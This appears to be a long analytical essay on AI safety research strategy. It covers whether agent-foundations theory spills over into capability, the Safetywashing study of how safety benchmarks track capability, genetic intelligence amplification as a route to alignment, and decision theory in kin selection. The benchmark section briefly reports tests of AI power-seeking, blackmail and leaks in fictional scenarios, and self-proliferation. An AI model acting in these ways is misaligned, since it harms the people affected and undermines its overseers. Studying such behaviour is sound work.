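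This history doesn't settle whether secrecy was wise. A project that failed probably produced little that could spill over, so the policy may not have prevented any harm. Outside critics might have found a flaw in the theory sooner, but they might equally have failed to understand it. Secrecy does prevent transfer to other fields, because biologists can't test or use a theorem they haven't seen.

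### Whether theory is the safer kind of research

Kosoy, by contrast, publishes the mathematics of infra-Bayesianism but keeps practical versions private, so in effect she treats the theory as the less risky part. This is reasonable because, as with logical induction, the theory needs a lot of further work before it can improve a real system. A researcher who keeps only that later work private can still get criticism of the theory.

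In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy says that dangerous AI is probably not quite as close as many people who worry about it believe, and that regulation can at best delay it. Somebody would still have to use the extra time to find out how to align AI, which she hopes her theory will help with. But extra time also makes spillover more likely, because it gives other people more chance to turn a theorem into a better algorithm. Soares had pointed out that if existing methods were already about to produce general AI, theory would have little chance to influence capability research.

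AI that proves theorems could shorten that wait. *Theory uplift differentially benefits safety*, a 2026 LessWrong post, predicted near-superhuman mathematical AI by early 2027. It argued that people will want mathematical guarantees if alignment is hard, and that such AI will make them easier to obtain. One reply suggested that AI might become superhuman at proving well-specified statements without becoming superhuman at inventing good concepts. This matters for agent foundations, which needs agreed definitions more than proofs. Capability researchers can also use the same AI, so the post's conclusion holds only if proofs help safety more than they help capability.

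In 2020 Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, scored areas of research out of ten in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, calling the scores "entirely subjective". Agent foundations got 3 for helpfulness to existential safety and 8 for educational value. Reinforcement learning with several agents got 2 for helpfulness. Work on keeping AI reliable in situations unlike its training got 1, because companies already have strong commercial reasons to do it.

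The 3 for agent foundations is hard to interpret. An area could get this score by helping a little, or by helping a lot and also doing harm, and Critch thought people could use a better understanding of agents to help or to do harm. The scores for reliability work are more informative. They take into account a factor missing from the table of years, which is that a safety researcher saves very little time by producing a result that companies would soon have produced anyway.

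### The *Safetywashing* study

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence that could replace such judgements by asking whether models do better on common safety tests simply because they are more capable. If so, a company could train a larger model and use its higher scores to present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

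Ren and colleagues collected the scores of several dozen language models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They put the tests on the same scale and used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation among the 26 models trained to chat or follow instructions, so they used each model's position on it as its capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. A higher safety score always means a safer model.

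| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understanding long passages (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | giving answers people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
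| Human-written jailbreaks | refusing harmful requests despite trick prompts | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests were closely tied to general capability. The sharpest contrast was within ethics, where more capable models knew more about what is right but tended to behave worse on MACHIAVELLI (a correlation of −0.50). That test uses text adventure games to measure how far a model seeks power and harms others.

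A test's scoring rule can matter as much as its subject. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is always 70% sure and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 99% sure and right 99% of the time. But the Brier score, a common measure that penalises errors, adds a term for each model's remaining uncertainty. That term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the first model and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the second, so the more accurate model looks much better calibrated. Among the language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

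Ren and colleagues listed plausible arguments for and against working on each area and found that the arguments were poor guides to the correlations. They accept that speculation can help to identify dangers, but they consider alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" for choosing research on machine learning. This puts them at odds with Altair and with MIRI, whose staff had to judge by argument alone which insights were likely to spill over.

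However, the study measures how safety scores change as capability rises, not spillover, which is how safety research affects capability. Suppose a team trains a model to avoid common misconceptions. The high correlation for TruthfulQA suggests that a larger model would have done better on the test anyway, so the team may have wasted its effort. The correlation doesn't show that the team's work made the model better at mathematics or brought dangerous AI closer. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on problems that scale won't solve, which is close to Critch's reason for giving reliability work a 1.

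The study also provides little evidence about agent foundations, because it covers only areas with established tests, and there is no benchmark for scoring definitions of agency.

### Later tests of the finding

Several groups have since found that the link between capability and safety varies a great deal. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily AI agents turn to dangerous capabilities, in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation. Models' safety on this test correlated only weakly (about 0.10) with their ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had examined an earlier version of LMArena as a test of alignment, and its later use as a measure of capability lends some support to their complaint about it.

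Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared models' scores on tests for AI agents with their capability, measured by two exams of academic knowledge. Among about 20 models, the more capable ones were better at ordinary customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). When Wang and colleagues extended the second comparison to 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16, but the uncertainty was too large to tell whether it had changed.

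Their results also show how easily a small sample can mislead. With seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless behaviour in records of other agents seemed to be worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Ren and colleagues had 26 chat models, which is better but still few. If those models are treated as independent, a measured correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6. An error of that size would not change the conclusion for the tests with the highest correlations in the table, but it makes it hard to tell whether borderline tests are tied to capability.

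The largest of these studies, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), collected results for 53 models on 56 tests, 39 of them about safety. It found that tests of ethics were more closely related to capability tests than to one another, as were tests of bias, of privacy and of unsafe behaviour. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the relationship was strongly negative, so more capable models did worse. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias test that companies report for a new model, followed reasoning ability more closely than other measures of bias. These patterns held for models released before and after October 2024.

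This supports the original finding that many safety tests partly measure capability, and adds a problem that Ren and colleagues did not address. Tests with the same stated subject often ranked models differently on safety. A shared format, especially marking by another language model, predicted agreement between two tests better than a shared subject did. The figure of "around half" therefore applies to the tests Ren and colleagues chose in 2024, and a different selection could have given a different figure. A better way to find out whether a particular piece of research improved the balance between safety and capability would be to apply it to one model and measure both before and after.

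### Why the years are hard to estimate

Such an experiment works for a training method, which affects a model immediately, but not for a theorem whose main consequences may come ten years later through other people's ideas. *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?*, a post about disagreements over theory, illustrates the difficulty with older science. It is unclear which parts of a mobile phone would not exist without the theory of relativity, or how different biology would be now if Darwin's theory had arrived 50 years later. Historians can't quantify these theories' effects even with ample evidence of what followed, and someone assessing a new theory of agents has to do so before it has had any consequences.

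The estimate also has to be quite precise to be useful. Suppose an assessor is confident that a result will save alignment research 1 to 3 years and bring dangerous AI 1 to 3 years closer, which is far more than anyone knows about a real theorem. The shortfall in the earlier example could still end up anywhere from 3 to 7 years, so the assessor couldn't say whether the result was good or bad.

Google's use of embedded agency to study AI systems that learn together is a real example of such spillover. To measure the spillover, one would have to know whether the Google researchers would have reached the idea without the earlier work on embedded agency, how much more capable the idea will make these systems, and whether it will also make groups of them easier to keep safe.

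## The case for raising human intelligence through biology

Some people hope to use genetics to produce children who will grow up to be much more intelligent than today's researchers and solve alignment. Unlike the study of bacteria, this plan needs no theory of agents, so its success would not count as transfer from agent foundations. The field's only contribution to the plan is one researcher who left agent foundations to work on it.

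### From logical uncertainty to genetics

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, joined MIRI in June 2017. The Foresight Institute's *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen* page lists his subjects as logical uncertainty, logical counterfactuals (what would follow if a settled mathematical fact were different) and ways of making decisions that an agent would still endorse after examining itself. He spent seven years at MIRI and then co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, according to Doom Debates' *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025). The project runs conferences, publishes technical roadmaps and tries to attract money and scientists to neglected steps, while universities and companies do most of the laboratory work.

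In a 2026 FAQ, *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, Benson-Tilsen regrets not having started on reprogenetics a decade earlier, "rather than bashing my head against the AGI alignment problem". He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can improve itself and would probably take over the world soon after someone built it.

He thinks people alive today can't solve alignment in the time they have, which he puts at some decades. In his view they lack the right ideas, and money buys few of those. Like Kosoy, he thinks a delay solves nothing unless someone uses the extra time to find a lasting answer. He therefore wants human intelligence amplification, which means raising cognitive ability by biological or other means. After comparing the methods, he concluded that changing the genomes of future children was the only one likely both to work and to be possible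 soon, so he tries to speed that up.

The case depends on its first step. If ordinary researchers, perhaps with AI assistants, can solve alignment within ten years, then solving it doesn't require a new generation of geniuses.

### Seven standard deviations

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen set the goal of creating many people seven standard deviations above the average in cognitive ability. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so this would be an IQ of 205, far beyond what any test can measure. About one person in a billion is at least six standard deviations above average and about one in a trillion is at least seven, so among the world's eight billion people, about eight reach six and almost certainly nobody reaches seven.

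He chose the figure because he thinks the philosophical problems are beyond everyone now living. He didn't choose a higher one because larger changes to human development bring more risk. The figure is therefore a guess about how hard alignment is, and no one has measured how the chance of solving it rises with intelligence.

His more recent aim, given in the discussion under the FAQ, is lower. He hopes that parents who want to will be able to safely have a child with an expected IQ of about 175, which he equates with one-in-a-million genius. About 8,000 people alive today are that able, so the newer aim depends on having many more of them rather than on creating a kind of person who has never existed. This makes the biology more plausible. It also weakens the argument, because recruiting some of the existing 8,000 would be much quicker than waiting for new ones to grow up.

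### The proposed methods

| Method | How it would raise intelligence | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Editing genes in adult brains | puts variants that go with high IQ into living brain cells | a safe way to reach enough cells; and since childhood learning periods are over, 2 or 3 standard deviations is an optimistic ceiling |
| Brain implants | join distant brain areas, or two people's brains, through electrodes | probably over a million connections, where current implants have under 10,000; electrodes that don't kill more neurons than they record |
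| Transplanting neurons | adds more than 100 million lab-grown cells to a brain | high-quality lab-grown neurons, safe surgery, and a way to make the new cells useful |
| Signalling molecules | return parts of an adult brain to a childlike capacity for learning | evidence that this is possible once the brain has pruned its connections |
| Brain emulation | runs a copy of a human brain on a computer and improves it | an understanding of the slower processes in neurons; partial success could also speed up dangerous AI |
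| Choosing or editing a future child's genome | gives the child many variants that go with high IQ | a way to put the altered cell into a state from which a healthy baby can develop |

Methods for raising intelligence in adults look faster than genetic methods because they don't require waiting for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen says he would join a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop one, but without such a project he expects adult methods to take decades too. Each trial might last a year and yield one data point, and animal tests can't show whether a treatment makes people more intelligent. Genetic methods can use data from the billions of people who already carry different genetic variants.

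Those methods require a cell with the chosen genome. Scientists could edit a cell directly or use iterated meiotic selection, which metacelsus proposed in *Meiosis is all you need*. Cells in a dish would go through meiosis, the division that halves and reshuffles the genome to make eggs and sperm. Scientists would keep the cells with the best variants, fuse them in pairs and repeat. A third option, chromosome selection, would assemble one cell from the best available copy of each chromosome. *High-Fidelity Human Chromosome Transfer and Elimination* (Petris, Grazioli and van Bijsterveldt, 2025) describes moving a human chromosome into other cells and using it to replace the matching one with little genetic damage. Scientists would also have to tell which copy of a chromosome they were handling, a problem the Berkeley Genomics Project discusses in *Chromosome identification methods*.

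The main obstacle afterwards is that an ordinary cell has the wrong chemical marks on its DNA. In eggs and sperm, these marks control which genes are active in the embryo. Growing eggs or sperm from stem cells might solve this. Katsuhiko Hayashi grew mouse eggs this way in 2016, and the pups were healthy and fertile. In *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026), the company Conception reported making immature human eggs from blood cells that it had first turned into stem cells. Its chief executive said that a lot of work remained before it would consider clinical trials (Raj, 2026, *US startup creates human egg cells from stem cells*).

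A group in Oregon instead put the nuclei of skin cells into emptied donor eggs and made them shed half their chromosomes. Superinteressante's *Cientistas criam óvulos fecundáveis a partir de células da pele humana* reports that the group made 82 such eggs, and about 9% grew after fertilisation to the stage at which IVF clinics transfer embryos. All the embryos had chromosome errors. The senior author, Shoukhrat Mitalipov, thought patients would have to wait at least a decade. *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis* (Delange, 2026) raises similar scientific and safety concerns about lab-made sperm. These groups are trying to treat infertility, which helps Benson-Tilsen because they will develop much of the technology regardless of anyone's views on AI.

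### Predicting intelligence from genes

To choose among genomes, scientists use a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. Benson-Tilsen cites a score that explains just over 12% of the differences in people's IQ. The correlation between the score and IQ is the square root of that figure, about 0.35, so the expected gain is

$$\text{gain in IQ} \approx 0.35 \times \text{gain in score}$$

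with both gains in standard deviations. Raising the score by 10 standard deviations should then raise IQ by about 3.5, or some 50 points. For the newer target of 5 standard deviations the score would have to rise by about 14, and for the original 7 it would have to rise by about 20. Better scores would make this easier. If one explained 25% of the differences, the correlation would be 0.5 and a rise of 10 would be enough for the newer target.

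This arithmetic assumes that the effects keep adding up. Benson-Tilsen points to a 2026 study in *Nature* that shows no visible departure from a straight line up to about 2 standard deviations. But nobody has ever had a score 10 standard deviations above average, so there is no direct evidence about how such a child would turn out. Variants that are harmless separately might do damage in combination. Benson-Tilsen lists the effect of pushing a score that far as one of the field's unknowns, and he expects that pushing any trait too far would eventually harm health.

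Part of the scores' apparent predictive power comes from upbringing, because parents who pass on favourable variants often also provide favourable homes. The scores are less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people in the original studies. Selecting strongly for test results also affects any other traits that the same variants influence. One reader suspected that some variants raise intelligence by making people less happy. Benson-Tilsen expects side effects to be small, since high IQ is mostly uncorrelated, or slightly positively correlated, with other good traits. That is reasonable for modest increases, but scientists would need decades to find out whether it held for large ones.

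### Yudkowsky and Soares's condition

Yudkowsky and Soares also want to make people more intelligent, but they think the world has to stop the race to superintelligence first. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that enhancement is not a plan for surviving "in 2028 or 2032". They expect even researchers well beyond Einstein's level to fail if they have to beat the AI industry to a safe design, and to need years or decades without a competitor.

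Yudkowsky and Soares hope mainly for better judgment about which ideas will work, more than for faster thinking. Alchemists repeatedly believed they had found the way to make gold because they couldn't tell a clever-sounding idea from one that worked. Science usually survives this weakness because experiments expose the mistakes, but a mistake with superintelligence could kill everyone who might have learned from it. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people one or two steps beyond Einstein might notice when they were fooling themselves, and come to expect an idea to work only when it would.

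More intelligence may not produce that kind of judgement. Isaac Newton, for example, spent years on alchemy. Yudkowsky and Soares are themselves unsure that the plan would work, but they call it the most promising of several that deserve investment.

The halt would itself be a huge undertaking. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI have drafted a treaty for it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would stop dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe applications. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. Benson-Tilsen considers a pause a top priority, but he would speed up the genetic work with or without one because he isn't convinced that AGI is close.

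### Whether there is time

Benson-Tilsen concedes that the plan is almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years, because the technology must be developed first and the children then need 15 to 20 years to grow up. In the discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification), he guesses that $200 million to $1 billion could produce the technology in 5 or 10 years. Current funding is far smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give a total of $2 to $4 million in 2026 across all kinds of human enhancement, according to *SFF's HSEE grant round human intelligence amplification* (2026). One critic guessed that even a gain of 20 or 30 IQ points was about 50 years away, because cautious scientists would want to see a lightly modified generation reach adulthood before attempting larger changes.

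Suppose the technology takes 10 years, the first children take 20 to grow up, and they then need 20 more to solve alignment, which is the average in Benson-Tilsen's model in *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022). Alignment would be solved in year 50. If dangerous AI has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it hasn't arrived by then is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If extra effort brought the solution forward to year 40, the chance would be 0.95^40, or about 13%. Ten years' acceleration would therefore raise the chance of solving alignment before dangerous AI arrives by about 5 percentage points.

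| Yearly chance of dangerous AI | None by year 30, when the first children are 20 | None by year 40 | None by year 50 | Gain from finishing in year 40, not 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 67% | 61% | 6 points |
| 3% | 40% | 30% | 22% | 8 points |
| 5% | 21% | 13% | 8% | 5 points |
| 10% | 4% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1 point |
| 20% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.01 points |

The FAQ uses the 5% and 10% cases to argue that the plan is worthwhile even for people who expect AGI soon. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a great deal. But the estimates in the last column are generous, because they assume that the enhanced people always succeed and that nobody else would have prevented disaster. Ten years is also a lot for any project to save. At a 5% yearly chance, moving the solution from year 50 to year 49 lowers the risk by only 0.4 percentage points.

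The AGI timeline affects the calculation far more than anything else, and Benson-Tilsen's is longer than most of his readers'. He argues that current models owe most of their abilities to imitating human work, need far more examples than people do, and are poor at inventing new concepts. He also doubts that AI will greatly speed up the research that matters most for AGI. When a commenter cited models that had found new theorems and software exploits, he replied that he had never expressed much doubt about those abilities.

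That reply is partly fair, but AI models have since settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and AI companies use them in a growing share of their research. These developments make it harder to rely on a large gap in originality and make the lower rows of the table more plausible than when he built the model, though they don't prove that AGI is near. Liron Shapira, who debated the question with him in Doom Debates' *Is AGI Really Decades Away?* (2025), supports the plan but doubts that it will make much progress before AGI arrives.

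A constant yearly chance of AGI may also be the wrong assumption. Someone might think that AGI has an 80% chance of arriving within 15 years, but that if it doesn't, there must be some obstacle, and the chance drops to 3% a year. Finishing in year 40 instead of year 50 would then raise the chance of finishing before AGI by about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.9 if the yearly chance were constant and also reached 80% in 15 years. So someone who expects AGI soon can still see some value in preparing for it to arrive late.

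A lasting halt would make the most difference. If it cut the yearly chance from 10% to 1%, the chance of having 50 years would rise from 0.5% to 61%. No realistic acceleration of the biology would help nearly as much, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's order of priorities. Benson-Tilsen's best reply is that very few people work on speeding up intelligence amplification. He asks whether a newcomer would rather be the third person doing that or the 3,000th working on AI safety. This is a good reason for a few people to do the work, but not for most of the field to join them.

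### Whether cleverer people would build dangerous AI sooner

More intelligent people could work on either side of the problem, so their effect depends on differential progress. Benson-Tilsen has written out both cases.

In *HIA and X-risk part 1* he begins with a reversal test. Few people think that making humanity less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if today's level were the best one, so raising it should probably help. He adds that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. People trying to build AGI can fail many times and learn from each attempt, but an aligned AGI has to work the first time, so foresight matters more. A society with many geniuses curing diseases would also have less reason to risk building AGI, and more able AI researchers might see the danger and stop.

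His case against enhancement, in part 2, is at least as strong. AI developers can run many experiments at once, see quickly what works and combine one another's ideas. Alignment researchers have few useful experiments and often have to understand one obstacle before they can look for the next, so extra people help them less. Companies also pay very well for capability research. Enhancement would do little for regulation, which depends on slowly persuading people who are already adults. It would help unconventional research, the kind most likely to continue in secret during a halt, more than the huge training runs that governments can detect.

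The nearest thing to direct evidence is how very able people behave now. A commenter on part 2 noted that millions of people have IQs above 145, yet almost none of them work on the risks of AI, even after years of public warnings, and concluded that good strategic judgement has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. Rafe Kennedy, who gave $7,000 to the Berkeley Genomics Project, raises a similar worry on the project's funding page, *accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*. Kennedy writes that the mathematician John von Neumann was probably more intelligent than the founders of the AI risk field but might well have chosen to work on capabilities. Kennedy still expects the plan to halve existential risk if it works and there is time.

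Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment gains most from extremely intelligent people, whereas capability research also gains from people who are only somewhat more intelligent. If he is right, enhancing a small group far beyond any living scientist would favour alignment, while a moderate rise across a large population would favour capabilities. He assumes that the technology will be open to everyone, because restricting it would be unfair and probably impossible, and he has lowered his target for enhancement. Both choices make the plan more acceptable, but they also move it towards the moderate, widespread rise that would favour capabilities.

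### Values, consent and eugenics

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that enhanced people would at least start out human, with essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else, whereas an AI may have nothing in common with people beyond an ability to imitate them. They admit that a group assigned to build superintelligence might try to seize power, but they think the danger is manageable if the members are visibly altruistic to begin with, their intelligence rises slowly and a well-designed institution employs them.

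These safeguards suit a chosen team better than a technology that any parent can use. In reply to a similar fear, Benson-Tilsen argues that the children would grow up in many countries with many different beliefs, and so would be unlikely to act as a bloc. He also says they might differ from other people, because their parents might be unusually willing to break norms or because hostility from others might make them reckless. Kennedy would like to check that a child wasn't likely to be unusually cruel or domineering, but genetic predictors of personality are weak. It seems much safer to expect ordinary human values from a person with an IQ of 175 than from an AI, but there are no living people seven standard deviations above average to judge by.

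Many people object to the plan for reasons unrelated to AI. A future child can't consent to it, and some critics see a return to the eugenics of the twentieth century, when governments sterilised people they considered unfit. Benson-Tilsen answers that parents already make many choices for children who can't consent, and that eugenics imposed one official idea of a good person, whereas he wants parents to decide for themselves. He takes seriously the risk that an authoritarian government could force parents to choose obedient children. He also acknowledges a large Pew survey in which people generally regarded changing a baby's genes for intelligence as a misuse of technology, though many would support it to prevent serious disease.

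Despite his own motive, Benson-Tilsen thinks society should mostly leave AI out of the decision and ask whether the technology is good for the children. He worries that creating them to save the world would treat them partly as tools. The children might prefer to do something else anyway.

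## Decision theory in the study of natural selection

Benson-Tilsen set aside the theory of agents when he turned to genetics, but some biologists and philosophers have used theories of choice to study evolution. They mainly try to explain altruism, and their explanations closely match the decision theories that give different answers to Newcomb's problem. It is less clear that biologists have learned anything new from decision theory.

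Every evening, some workers of the Brazilian ant *Forelius pusillus* seal their nest from the outside and then die in the cold. Birch's review of a 2018 book, *Agents and Goals in Evolution, by Samir Okasha*, uses these ants to show how natural it is to credit animals with goals and strategies. Natural selection ought to remove a gene that makes workers sacrifice themselves, unless the sacrifice helps the gene spread in some other way. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed how this could happen. The nestmates that the workers protect are their relatives, so they are likely to carry the same gene.

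### Hamilton's rule

Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, use a simple model in which organisms interact in pairs. An altruist (*A*) gives its partner *b* extra offspring at a cost of *c* offspring to itself. A selfish organism (*S*) gives nothing. Offspring always have their parent's type. The average gains are:

$$\text{altruist: } b\,P(A \mid A) - c \qquad\quad \text{selfish: } b\,P(A \mid S)$$

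*P*(*A* | *A*) is the chance that an altruist's partner is also an altruist, and *P*(*A* | *S*) is the chance that a selfish organism's partner is one. Altruists therefore leave more offspring if

$$b\,[P(A \mid A) - P(A \mid S)] > c$$

The difference in brackets is the relatedness, *r*, so altruism spreads when *rb* > *c*, which is Hamilton's rule. If partners meet at random, *r* is zero and altruism dies out. For full siblings *r* is normally 1/2.

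Suppose *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *r* = 1/2, and 20% of the population are altruists. This relatedness arises if, for example, half of all partners share a type by descent and the rest meet at random. An altruist's partner is then an altruist 60% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), and a selfish organism's partner is an altruist 10% of the time (0.5 × 0.2). Altruists gain 3 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.8 offspring on average, and selfish organisms gain 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. The difference of 0.5 equals *rb* − *c* and stays the same however common altruists are. If each organism would otherwise have one offspring, altruists rise from 20% to about 26% of the population in one generation and eventually take over.

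### Evidential and causal versions

The probabilities in this derivation are the ones EDT uses. *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms, 1994) argued that Richard Jeffrey's evidential theory is the right framework for evolution whenever some types are more likely than others to meet. *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”* (Skyrms, 2002) then derived Hamilton's rule from that theory. An organism that follows EDT and cares only about its own offspring would help its sibling. Its own helping is evidence that its sibling helps too, so it expects 0.8 extra offspring if it helps and 0.3 if it doesn't.

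An organism that follows CDT and cares only about its own offspring would refuse to help its sibling, because by helping it loses one offspring and gets none back, whether or not the sibling helps. It would help if it counted each of its sibling's offspring as half of one of its own, because it would then give up 1 to gain 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. This is the idea behind inclusive fitness, Hamilton's measure of an organism's success, which adds the organism's effects on its relatives, weighted by relatedness.

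Relatedness can be counted in the probabilities or in the values, but not in both. The table shows the net gain from helping a full sibling when helping reduces the helper's own fitness by 1.

| How the organism decides | Benefit of 3 | Benefit of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, own offspring only | −1 | −1 |
| EDT, own offspring only | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| CDT, sibling's offspring count half | 0.5 | −0.25 |
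| EDT, sibling's offspring count half | 1.75 | 0.25 |

The middle two rows agree with Hamilton's rule, under which helping spreads when the benefit is 3 and dies out when it is 1.5. In the last row, the organism counts relatedness twice, so it wrongly helps even when the benefit is 1.5.

The match with EDT applies to types of organism more than to individual choices. The gene is a common cause of both siblings' behaviour, much like the lesion that causes both smoking and cancer. If one organism helped without carrying the gene, its sibling would be no more likely to help in return. Selection favours helping because carriers of the gene are, on average, more likely than non-carriers to have siblings who help. FDT would also recommend helping if siblings with the same gene counted as running the same decision procedure, but nobody has shown how to decide whether they do.

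The derivation above counts all the offspring an organism has, including those it owes to its partner's help. Biologists call this direct or neighbour-modulated fitness. Inclusive fitness instead counts the help an organism gives, and the total is the same. Martens (2019), in *Hamilton meets causal decision theory*, accepts that the two methods are mathematically equivalent but denies that they explain equally well what causes altruism to spread. Martens compares inclusive fitness to CDT and argues that only inclusive fitness separates the causes without ambiguity. This fits the example, since an altruist's act causes its sibling's gain but is only correlated with the help the altruist receives.

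The causal version applies more narrowly, however. *Hamilton's two conceptions of social fitness* (Birch, 2016) shows that the equivalence assumes that the effects of different acts roughly add up and that each organism controls the effects credited to it. If organisms lack this control, direct fitness may still work but inclusive fitness does not.

### When benefits do not add up

An example in Skyrms's 2002 paper uses decision theory to expose a mistake in biology. Two clones play a game in which mutual cooperation gives each 3 offspring and mutual defection gives each 2. If only one defects, it gets 7 and its partner gets 1. Clones always act alike, so cooperators get 3, defectors get 2, and cooperation must win.

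In 1971 Hamilton suggested a shortcut for such games, adding *r* times the partner's payoff to one's own. This worked for the siblings in his example but gives the wrong answer for clones, whose relatedness is 1. A cooperator paired with a cooperator scores 3 + 3 = 6 and a defector paired with a cooperator scores 7 + 1 = 8, so the shortcut implies that defectors could invade a population of cooperators. Skyrms used EDT's conditional probabilities to show where the error arises, but noted that the most careful biologists, including Hamilton in 1964, had already avoided it.

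Okasha and Martens show that the shortcut is reliable when costs and benefits add up, but can fail when they don't. They find that a formula the biologist Alan Grafen published in 1979 works in both cases. It averages the payoff the organism would get if its partner behaved the same way, with weight *r*, and the payoff it gets given the partner's actual behaviour, with weight 1 − *r*.

If help in the earlier example is worth less when both partners give it, so that two altruists gain 1.2 each instead of 2, the population in the model settles at 25% altruists. Rational players trying to maximise Grafen's quantity would also help 25% of the time, whereas players using Hamilton's shortcut would help about 42% of the time. Grafen's formula, published 38 years before Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, is also close to how an FDT agent would treat a partner with probability *r* of being its copy.

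Okasha and Martens don't know whether the result holds for more realistic genetics or for organisms with several partners, and they assume that relatedness stays constant as the population evolves. Paternotte (2020) examines the limits of their approach and questions how fruitful it is.

Birch and Okasha (2015), in *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, distinguish a general version of Hamilton's rule, which is always true, from versions that need extra assumptions. In the general version, statistical averages replace the fixed cost and benefit. These averages can change as altruists become more or less common, so they can't define a stable goal for an organism. Allen et al. (2013) call the statistical method useless for prediction, partly because it fails to distinguish correlation from causation, a complaint similar to one that causal decision theorists make about EDT.

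### Whether organisms decide anything

None of this requires an ant to calculate. Someone could object that "the ant chooses to help" is only a colourful way to say that genes become more or less common in a population. Skyrms comes close to this view when he argues that the real players in evolutionary game theory are strategies, because strategies outlast individuals.

Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology at the University of Bristol, answers the objection in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). The book is about "agential thinking", in which biologists treat an evolved organism as if it were pursuing a goal. Okasha argues that treating natural selection itself as an agent often leads to confusion, since selection doesn't reliably maximise anything. He thinks treating an organism as an agent can be justified if its traits evolved because they contributed to a single overall goal, its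 fitness, a condition he calls "unity of purpose".

To Okasha, calling an organism an agent is a metaphor, but one that can reflect real biological facts. These include flexible behaviour, movement towards an end-point despite disturbances, and traits that evolved because they raised fitness. Okasha answers "a bit of both" to the question of whether agential thinking is objective or just a human habit of projection. Okasha also doesn't think that theory alone can justify expecting organisms to maximise fitness, so biologists have to check each case.

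Some plants fail the test because certain mitochondrial genes make them unable to produce pollen, which helps those genes reach the next generation but doesn't help the plant. Male sterility makes sense as a goal of the genes but not of the plant. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, a review of the book, Wilson objects that few organisms would qualify if every trait had to serve one goal, and that human agents are often divided too. If unity comes in degrees, as Wilson suggests, the test alone can't settle whether to treat the plant or its genes as the agent.

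Birch thinks the comparison with choice fits organisms much better than genes. A flexible animal has options, even if it doesn't deliberate, while talk of a gene "choosing" is a convenient fiction about one variant replacing another. That seems a good answer to the charge that all such language is empty. But it gives less support to applying decision theory to the ants' altruism if the behaviour is fixed, because a behaviour can spread under Hamilton's rule even when the organism can't do anything else.

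Selection can also produce choices that no rational agent would make. In an example by the economist Arthur Robson, which Okasha discusses, organisms of type A have either 1 or 9 offspring with equal probability, and organisms of type B have either 1 or 8. An individual trying to have more offspring should prefer to be type A. But suppose that one chance event, such as a wet or dry summer, decides the result for every A in a generation, while each B's result is independent. Type B then outgrows type A in the long run. Over one good and one bad generation, the As multiply by 9 × 1 = 9, while the Bs average 4.5 offspring each generation and multiply by 4.5 × 4.5, or about 20.

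Standard rational choice theory can't justify an individual's preference for B, whatever the utility function. Birch sees a conflict of interest here between the organism and its genes, like the conflict between a company and an investor who owns shares in many companies. This is a serious problem for inferring an organism's goals from its behaviour, because a perfectly adapted organism might appear to have no consistent goal.

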